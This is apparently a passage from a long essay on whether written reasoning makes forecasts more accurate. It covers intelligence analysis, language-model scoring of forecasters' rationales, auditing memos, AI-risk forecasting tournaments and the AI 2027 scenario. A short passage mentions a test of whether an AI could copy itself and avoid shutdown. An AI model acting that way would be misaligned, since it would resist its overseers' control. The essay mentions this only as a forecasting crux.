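Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the smallest adjustment that fixes it is to subtract five percentage points from each. This correction, which requires no knowledge of the tribes, reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 reduced the error to 0.09, which is 61% below the original.

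These figures make the analysts look more knowledgeable than they were. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, slightly better than the typical analyst after correction. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because averages of random answers settle near 25% for each tribe. But the analysts' average ranking of the tribes improved steadily as more analysts were included, while averaging more random answers never improved the ranking, so the analysts did have some knowledge to pool.

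Most of the reduction in error came from averaging just two or three people's estimates. On this evidence, an agency with half a day to spare would do better to ask a second analyst for an independent estimate than to train the first one in ACH. But the result depends on the problem. The correction was so effective here because analysts gave four probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When asked only whether the man was friendly or hostile, they gave two probabilities that already added up to about 100%, so there would have been little to correct.

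### Software for reasoning in groups

In 2016 IARPA began a more ambitious attempt to improve on existing techniques. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* describes a planned four-and-a-half-year programme in which research teams would build and test software that combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing. The programme aimed mainly to improve analytic reasoning, and secondarily to help people communicate their reasoning and conclusions.

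The teams imposed very different amounts of structure. SWARM was a wiki-style platform where a group of around 24 people could assemble arguments together. BARD guided groups of about 12 through building a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows linking causes and effects and a table of probabilities for each item. BARD used a Delphi process for the group work and helped users turn the finished model into a written report.

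A Bayesian network can solve both of the problems in the chemical plant example. The group would enter the 2% base rate at the start and draw arrows from the informant's claim to all three reports that repeated it. The software would then give the second and third reports almost no additional weight, and the probability of weapons would stay near 1.5%. But the group still has to find out that the reports share a source and estimate the probabilities sensibly, because bad inputs can produce a wrong answer even when the software's arithmetic is correct.

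The BARD team's initial experiments suggested that the system helped people solve problems, reason and collaborate. A third team built TRACE, whose users worked alone. The team's paper, *User-centered design and experimentation to develop effective software for evidence-based reasoning* (2018), reports that a light structure seemed more effective than a rigid one. That fits with how ACH users had ignored the most rigid part of the procedure.

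A report can be better reasoned in this sense and still give a less accurate answer. Suppose one group writes a well-organised report on the chemical plant, with clear assumptions, alternatives and indicators. But the group counts the informant three times and gives an 87% chance that the plant makes weapons, which is what the evidence would imply if both kinds of plant were equally common. Another group writes "2%, because hardly any of these plants make weapons". Raters would probably prefer the first report, and would be right to on most of Directive 203's standards, but the second is far closer to the correct probability.

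ODNI has a scale for marking reports against the directive. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asks whether the scale is reliable (different raters give the same report similar marks) and valid (the marks measure what they are supposed to), and whether raters should add the marks into an overall score at all. Raters could all give a report similar marks even if those marks were not valid. To find out whether a tool such as SWARM or BARD improves judgement, researchers need to score the answers separately from the reasoning, using problems with known answers or forecasts with known outcomes.

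### How accurate are reviewed intelligence reports?

Real intelligence forecasts can be very good. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of the forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts determined what had happened.

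The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.240 if they had always forecast the overall frequency of the events. Their discrimination lowered the score from that baseline by 0.182, and their miscalibration raised it by only 0.016. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

The questions may have been easy. One forecast gave a 10% probability that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, and a layman might have given a similar estimate. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, though a rough allowance for these raised the score only to 0.090. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they found that the most important judgements in the reports were as accurate as the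 rest, and that forecasts made with near certainty did not discriminate better than the others. This is some evidence that easy topics were not the main reason for the good scores. However, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts in the follow-up were worded too imprecisely to convert into probabilities.

These forecasts went through the sort of review that supporters of documented reasoning recommend. Each analyst's manager reviewed them, and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend forecasts to several sceptical audiences may have made the analysts more careful, and that comments from managers and colleagues may have made the forecasts more accurate.

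The study can't show whether that is true, because every forecast was reviewed. The analysts were specialists, usually with postgraduate degrees, and many had worked or travelled in the countries they covered. They might have scored 0.074 or 0.060 without review. The political experts in Tetlock's study were under less pressure to justify themselves and made much worse forecasts, but they were answering different questions.

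Review may even have caused the forecasts' main flaw. The analysts were underconfident, meaning that likely events happened more often than they forecast and unlikely ones less often. Suppose an analyst drafts a forecast of 90%, her manager thinks this sounds rash, and they agree on 75%. If such events really happen 95% of the time, the change worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0375. The underconfidence was greater on forecasts that mattered more for policy, where one would expect managers to be most cautious. But analysts could also be more cautious about important questions on their own.

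As with the tribes, a mechanical correction worked well. Mandel and Barnes made each forecast more extreme, changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction after seeing the outcomes, so it would probably improve future forecasts somewhat less. Another agency would have to study its own errors before using such a correction.

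Finished intelligence reports are difficult to compare with another forecasting method when they contain no numbers. Stastny and Lehner compared American reports with a prediction market open only to US intelligence analysts. To get probabilities from the reports, they had five other analysts give their own forecasts, read the reports and then estimate the probability each report implied. The market's average Brier score was 0.188, presumably on the 0 to 1 scale, and the implied forecasts scored 0.252.

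In the commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) points out that the five analysts' own first forecasts scored 0.194, about as well as the market. Their estimates of what the reports implied were also closely related to what they already believed. The reports may have been inaccurate, or the analysts may have misjudged their meaning. When the analysts updated their own forecasts after reading the reports, their score improved to 0.150. They may have learned something from the reports, but by then they could also use more recent information.

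Mandel recommends giving the same questions to analysts using the conventional approach and to the prediction market. A similar trial could measure how managers' reviews affect accuracy. An agency could record each analyst's probability before the manager sees the draft and again after the review, then score both when the outcome is known. To find out whether analysts also think harder because they expect a review, the agency would have to tell some randomly chosen analysts that nobody will check their reasons.

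## Can a reviewer tell from the reasons which forecasts will be accurate?

A manager who reviews forecasts can improve them only if she can tell good ones from bad ones. If she can't do that after reading the reasons, her changes will spoil about as many forecasts as they improve. To find out how much a reader could learn from written reasons, researchers have collected thousands of rationales, measured features of the text, and checked whether those features predict accuracy.

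### Early attempts to find skill in the text

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where users can add written rationales to their probabilities. It compared the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate of 2,284 users who had written at least five rationales. The accurate forecasters' rationales were about 50% longer. They contained more numbers, more quotations from sources and less emotional language, focused more on the past, and expressed more uncertainty. A program trained on the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

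Even a single rationale helped identify accurate forecasters. When Zong and colleagues ranked forecasters by the first rationale each had written, about 35 of the top 50 belonged to the more accurate half of users. When they ranked them by the score of their first forecast, 32 did. The difference is small, but a reviewer can read a rationale on the day it arrives, while a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known.

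Reviewers usually want to know which forecast to trust, though, and good forecasters sometimes make bad forecasts. Zong and colleagues therefore also studied company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, comparing forecasts that were unusually accurate for the analyst who made them with ones that were unusually inaccurate. Their programs classified these correctly a little over 60% of the time.

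Expressed uncertainty was linked to accuracy in opposite ways in the two datasets. In one, skilled forecasters expressed more uncertainty than unskilled ones. In the other, an analyst's accurate forecasts expressed less uncertainty than the same analyst's inaccurate ones. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that people are more likely to be right when they feel sure. So a reviewer who has learned to trust her more cautious colleagues could go wrong by also trusting each colleague's most cautious forecasts.

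Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) started from a theory of good forecasting. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, they looked for comparison classes, the sets of similar past cases that give a forecaster a base rate. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored, which gives no base rate. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is a first step towards one.

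The researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes, using 200 rationales with and without them, and then applied it to tens of thousands more. The manuscript version, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, reports that forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people paid to forecast online and 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records from an earlier tournament. Forecasters were also more accurate if their rationales weighed competing considerations, using words like "however" more than words like "moreover".

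In one year of the earlier tournament, forecasters also ticked a box if they thought they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of their rationales. This supports asking for reasons in full, since a reviewer would have learned less from a checklist.

Most rationales in such datasets are informal. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) reports that they rarely fit the frameworks computational linguists use to analyse arguments, but still help in combining a crowd's forecasts.

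### Sixty patterns and one score

The largest study of the question is Karvetski, Huang and colleagues' *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). Most of the team works at the Forecasting Research Institute. Instead of counting words, they used a language model, which can recognise an argument however the forecaster phrases it. Their data came from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, whose final season included the accountability experiment by Chang and colleagues. Many of the tournament's 424,764 rationales were useless for this purpose, including more than 37,000 in which forecasters had simply chosen the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast". Karvetski and colleagues kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463.

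The researchers then listed sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected "statistical reasoning" to go with accurate forecasts and "simplification bias" (oversimplifying a complex situation) to go with inaccurate ones. They gave GPT-4o the question, the forecaster's probability and the rationale, and had it score each pattern as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). They dropped ten patterns that hardly ever appeared and used a statistical procedure to combine the rest into a single score, setting the weights on some rationales and testing them on others.

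Of the 23 patterns clearly related to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 went in the predicted direction. Forecasts were less accurate when the rationale showed extreme confidence or confirmation bias, and more accurate when the probability matched the rationale. Causal arguments appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical arguments in 19%.

The scores for individual patterns are less reliable than the combined score. When the researchers had GPT-4o look for one pattern at a time in 500 rationales, it reported a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497. When it scored all sixty patterns together, it found a match in nearly every case. If a reviewer told an analyst that the model had found a mismatch between their forecast and their rationale, that result might only reflect how the model was prompted.

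To allow for question difficulty, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the last 11 forecasts on the same question. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure of accuracy for individual forecasts. Across forecasters, using season averages for those who had written at least ten rationales that season, the correlation was 0.51. Older methods of text analysis gave correlations of 0.06 for individual forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters.

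Someone who used the score to pick the more accurate of two forecasts would be right about 56% of the time, compared with about 67% when picking the more accurate of two forecasters. These percentages are a rough guide and would be exact only if both measures followed bell curves.

### Why forecasters are easier to judge than forecasts

The second figure is higher mainly because luck matters less over many forecasts. If an event really has a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale whatever happens. One who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, an average of 0.29. The second forecast is worse, but it gets the better score half the time, and nobody could predict when by reading the rationales. Over 30 unrelated questions of this kind, the second forecaster would have the better average score only about one time in ten.

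Averaging also makes the text score more reliable, because someone who usually looks for a base rate may forget to mention it in one rationale. The two correlations also use different measures of accuracy. The correlation for single forecasts uses only the forecast made with the first rationale. The correlation for forecasters uses accuracy over the whole life of each question, so people who keep their forecasts up to date score better. Part of the 0.51 may therefore come from diligence, which shows in the first rationale but improves accuracy through later updates.

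A manager who reads the same analyst's work every week can benefit from this averaging. The 0.19 figure is closer to the situation of someone who reviews a single document, such as an outside reviewer of an AI developer's risk report.

### Better for rejecting than for choosing

The score was more useful for finding bad forecasts than for finding excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups, from the lowest text score to the highest. In the lowest group, Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the recent median. In the third group, they were 0.04 worse. Accuracy then improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. When forecasters were compared instead of individual forecasts, accuracy kept rising at higher scores, but most of the gain was again at the bottom.

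This limits what a reviewer could achieve with the score. If she replaced every forecast in the lowest group with the recent median, the average Brier score over all the forecasts would improve by about 0.13 / 9 = 0.014. But the forecasts were on average 0.04 worse than the median, so replacing all of them without reading the reasons would have helped almost three times as much. An organisation that can ask a dozen people should probably start by taking the median of their forecasts. Reading the reasons closely matters more when there is only one forecast.

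The next table shows how well the text score and other indicators predicted accuracy from one season to the next, as average correlations.

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Making small updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 |
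| Number of words | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best way to identify good forecasters, so a reviewer who has a forecaster's track record should use it. The text score was slightly better at identifying accurate single forecasts, and it doesn't require a track record, which most people who write about rare or unprecedented risks don't have.

Karvetski and colleagues also used each indicator to select forecasts before combining them. They combined the best ten or twenty of the first thirty forecasts on a question, as ranked by the indicator, and compared the result with the combination of all thirty. Selecting forecasters who had been accurate in the past, or whose rationales had good text scores on average, made the combined forecast more accurate. Selecting forecasts by the text scores of their own rationales made little difference, especially when the researchers took the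 median. This would make sense if the scores mainly help identify bad forecasts, since outliers already have little influence on a median.

### What human readers reward

People still do nearly all review. Karvetski and colleagues compared readers' ratings of rationales with accuracy, using 5,190 rationales from Chang and colleagues' experiment in the tournament's final season, each with at least three ratings. They later did the same with 42,809 rationales from an experiment on teamwork, in which participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts.

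| Correlation | Tournament, final season | Teamwork experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text score and accuracy of single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Human ratings and accuracy of single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Text score and accuracy of forecasters | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings and accuracy of forecasters | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Human ratings and length | 0.62 | 0.53 |

In the tournament, human ratings were almost useless for picking out accurate forecasts. They were much more closely related to length (measured as the square root of the word count), even though length was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the same forecasts (−0.03).

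Raters were right in tending to like rationales based on facts and dislike ones based on gut feeling, but they misjudged how much weight to give each feature. Once the researchers took the other features into account, length had the largest weight in predicting ratings but a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it made almost no difference to the ratings.

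Raters may well have favoured long rationales because they had noticed that good forecasters write more. In the full tournament data, better forecasters did write more (a correlation of 0.24), but the length of a particular rationale was unrelated to the accuracy of that forecast.

Disagreement between raters also doesn't explain why the ratings had little to do with accuracy. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.33, but about 11 people rated each rationale. By a standard formula, the average ratings from two such groups of 11 should have a correlation of about 11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) = 0.84. So the raters as a group had fairly stable views about which rationales were good.

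However, the comparison was unfair to the raters in two ways. They saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability, as a real reviewer would. If a rationale called an event very unlikely and the forecast was 60%, only GPT-4o could detect the contradiction. The raters also answered questions about usefulness and training, but were never asked how accurate they thought the forecast would be. If they had been, they might have given confidence and length different weights.

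In the teamwork experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the text score did (0.19 against 0.16). The experiment differed from the tournament in its questions, participants and rating scale, so it is hard to say why. It also had only 24 questions, and thousands of rationales on the same question share one outcome, so the small difference is less certain than the number of rationales suggests. The text score was better for judging forecasters in both datasets, but its lead in the tournament was not statistically significant, and only 141 forecasters there had enough rated rationales.

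GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions, and GPT-4o could have marked down rationales that those outcomes contradicted. The teamwork experiment avoids this problem because its questions had no answers until the summer of 2025. Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights they had estimated on the tournament to this experiment, and the correlations fell only from 0.19 to 0.16 for forecasts and from 0.51 to 0.46 for forecasters. The score worked even though forecasters in this experiment gave a range of values instead of a probability.

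### Justification memos in auditing

Auditors have long followed the practice that supporters of documented reasoning recommend. A junior auditor writes a memo justifying a judgement about the client, and a more senior one reviews it. Earlier experiments had mostly compared auditors who had to justify their decisions with auditors who did not, but *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared different kinds of memo. A supporting memo gives the evidence for the auditor's conclusion, a balanced memo gives the evidence on both sides, and a component memo goes through the parts of the judgement one at a time.

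The auditors had to assess a company's control environment, meaning the attitudes and arrangements by which its management prevents errors and fraud. Agoglia and colleagues based the case on a real client that had experienced fraud, and found that the kind of memo could change auditors' judgements. If the format leads a junior auditor to a mistaken judgement, her memo will contain the evidence that seemed relevant to her. A reviewer who relies on the memo may never see the rest, and no method of scoring its text would solve that problem.

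Because the experiment is based on a real fraud, the auditors' judgements can be checked against something close to a right answer, which is rare in auditing research. But with only one case, the experiment can't show whether a kind of memo makes auditors more accurate or only more suspicious.

Another experiment, *Audit Committee Support for Auditors* (2003), measured whether a justification persuades the people who receive it. Members of company audit committees considered a disagreement between an auditor and the company's management. Some received a justification based only on the size of the sum in dispute, and others received one that also discussed the consequences. How strongly they supported the auditor depended partly on which justification they received. They may have been right to find the fuller one more convincing, but the experiment measured support, which can rise whether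 or not the auditor is correct.

### What happens when writers learn what scores well?

The correlations between text and accuracy don't show that writing a rationale, or a better one, makes a forecast more accurate. Rationales were optional in the IARPA tournament, and the forecasters who wrote them often were somewhat better than average to begin with. The patterns in a good rationale, like the activities in Chang and colleagues' process score, may be signs of skill more than causes of it.

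The tournament came close to testing this, because its organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, which covered base rates and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained forecasters wrote longer rationales (43 words on average against 29), which contained more facts and more statistical reasoning even after adjusting for length. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 0.12 (trained) and 0.13 (untrained) standard deviations below average.

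The groups were too small to rule out that training improved accuracy by up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The manuscript of the 2022 study, which used more of the tournament's data, estimated a benefit of 0.09. Still, a reviewer who compared the two groups' rationales would have expected a much larger difference in accuracy than there was.

Rewarding forecasters for their process may make their written reasons an even weaker guide to accuracy. According to the same manuscript, trained team members who were judged on their process in the final year wrote 73 words per rationale, compared with 54 for members of other trained teams, but were no more accurate. They didn't know exactly what the process score measured, and writers who did know could tailor their rationales to it.

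Suppose 30 of 100 forecasts are weak, and a text score flags 18 of those along with 14 of the other 70. More than half of the 32 flagged forecasts are weak, so a reviewer with limited time should start with them. Now suppose the weak forecasters learn to remove words like "certainly" and add a base rate, without changing their probabilities. If their rationales then look like everyone else's, the score flags 6 of the 30 weak forecasts and 14 of the other 70. Only 30% of the flagged forecasts are weak, the same share as in the full set, so checking them first is no better than choosing at random.

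Some ways of improving the score would be welcome. A forecaster who notices that her argument implies 10% when she has written 40% should fix one or the other, and one who has to find a base rate may learn something from it. Changing the tone or adding paragraphs takes less effort and teaches her nothing. It has also become much easier since the tournament ended in 2015, because a forecaster can now ask a chatbot to rewrite a poor rationale in the style of a good one.

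A forecasting platform can partly protect itself by checking the score against new outcomes and changing the weights when the score stops working. This requires a steady supply of outcomes, so an organisation that used such a score on judgements about rare disasters could go on approving well-written rationales for years after the score had stopped predicting accuracy.

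## Have reasoned forecasts about AI come true?

The AI forecasts that matter most to people are about events that may be decades away or may never happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of the field, notes that forecasters cannot be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human mental work). It recommends tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away instead. Several projects have collected near-term and long-term forecasts with the reasons for them, and some of the near-term ones can now be scored.

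### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who were generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 89 were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

Participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions. Participants could change their forecasts at every stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

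The organisers asked for detailed rationales and gave prizes for good ones. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the organisers wanted rationales that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. They also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

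The tournament produced very little agreement about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

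0.38% and 3% can't both be the best estimate from the two groups' combined evidence, so at least one group failed to learn something from the other. Even if the groups had agreed, that would not have shown that their forecasts were accurate, as the Delphi experiments show.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result could embarrass them for decades. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

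Some participants had more mundane explanations. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of the question in the meantime. They described their teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes often seemed hastily written. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have had less to teach than the organizers assumed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with.

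Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, doesn't settle which group was right, because someone who knows a group's opinion well can score highly even if the group is wrong. Participants who scored better gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

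### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on those questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

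| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages look worse than they are. A benchmark can end up at many different scores, so even an ideal forecaster would not have given every outcome a high probability. If the percentages are the chances that AI would do at least as well as it did, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50% over many questions. The four outcomes also depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the errors are closer to one or two independent mistakes than to four. Even so, 9.7% is a bad miss,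 and all four errors were in the same direction.

The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but perhaps not because they reasoned better. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

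The forecasters' written rationales suggest that they had noticed the relevant evidence about AI but gave it too little weight. Hadshar's summary of the teams' rationales on AI risk includes the arguments that recent progress had been faster than predicted and that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Some participants used the second argument as a reason to doubt that such AI would arrive soon. A forecaster who accepted both arguments could instead have concluded that forecasts of AI should allow for faster progress.

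Individual participants were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple algorithms. Still, an organisation with similar questions could have done as well by extrapolating trends, without collecting written reasoning.

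The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the scores were no basis for preferring either side's estimate of the danger from AI.

One reason may be that the short-run questions had little to do with the long-run dispute. The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, so their scores could not differ much. The four AI outcomes are more informative than most, because the experts gave them higher probabilities, but they concern how fast AI improves, not whether it will become dangerous or whether people would manage to control it.

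### Eight weeks of argument

The institute next ran a smaller, more intensive debate. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

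According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and summarised each other's views. Over the project's eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments were not the reason.

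The gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but they remained far apart. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The institute found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

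The project was more successful at showing what the dispute was about. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% and 88%). They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would have some severe effect on humanity within a thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who saw only the risk forecasts for 2100 might have thought that the sceptics didn't believe in powerful AI at all.

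The groups also disagreed about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived. A more careful rationale is unlikely to persuade a reader who rejects that kind of argument altogether.

Participants therefore looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group less worried if it didn't. But even this crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating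 the median pair of participants. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and the institute leaves open how far a group that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of participants' rationales to find out why some people expected fast progress and others slow. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Many experts therefore expect something quite different from the median forecast.

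In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This would fit the XPT results, but it is weaker evidence than scoring all the panel's forecasts after their deadlines. If AI has already passed the score that the median expert predicted for a later date, the forecast was too low, but if AI is only improving faster than the forecast requires, the comparison assumes that it will keep doing so. It also matters who chose the benchmarks and when, because people are more likely to notice the ones with surprising results.

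An error about benchmarks also doesn't show how far to adjust a forecast about AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 and using a demanding definition of it. A panellist might underestimate AI's scores on every benchmark and still be right that benchmarks are a poor guide to its usefulness at work. Readers could use the rationales to find which panellists made that argument, and later results to judge whether it was a good one.

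Publishing the details has already helped to correct one error in how the Forecasting Research Institute reported its panel's forecasts. The institute asked people what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. It reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that rapid progress would occur. *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that the answer doesn't measure that chance. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panellists to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The critic could spot the error because the report printed the question, and comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting it.

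### Grading a detailed scenario

The XPT forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, but *AI 2027*, one of the most heavily documented forecasts about AI, overestimated it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within about three years. They supported it with long appendices on computing power, timelines and other assumptions.

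The scenario made many claims about 2025, so its authors could grade it early. They concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this towards 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman AI programmer arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75%, about 31 months, until November 2027. This is only a rough guide, because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, so an early delay would also delay the speed-up.

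The authors graded their own work, and an average pace depends on which measures they include and how they weight them. A scenario also can't be given a Brier score unless its claims come with probabilities. But Kokotajlo and colleagues could start checking their predictions within months, while forecasters who give only a year for AGI may learn nothing about their accuracy until that year.

Their written assumptions also helped them find where they had gone wrong. When they published a new model with later dates in December 2025, they attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI tools would speed up AI research before AI could do all the programming. Outsiders could check the original timelines model too. A blogger called titotal showed that it gave similar dates even after large changes to its estimate of what AI could already do, which a reader could not have discovered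 from the story alone.

This is the clearest case in AI forecasting of documentation helping people correct a forecast, but it doesn't yet show that the corrected forecasts are more accurate. The first grade may have been too low, and if so, anyone who slowed their expectations to 65% of the original pace overcorrected.

### When detail makes a forecast more convincing

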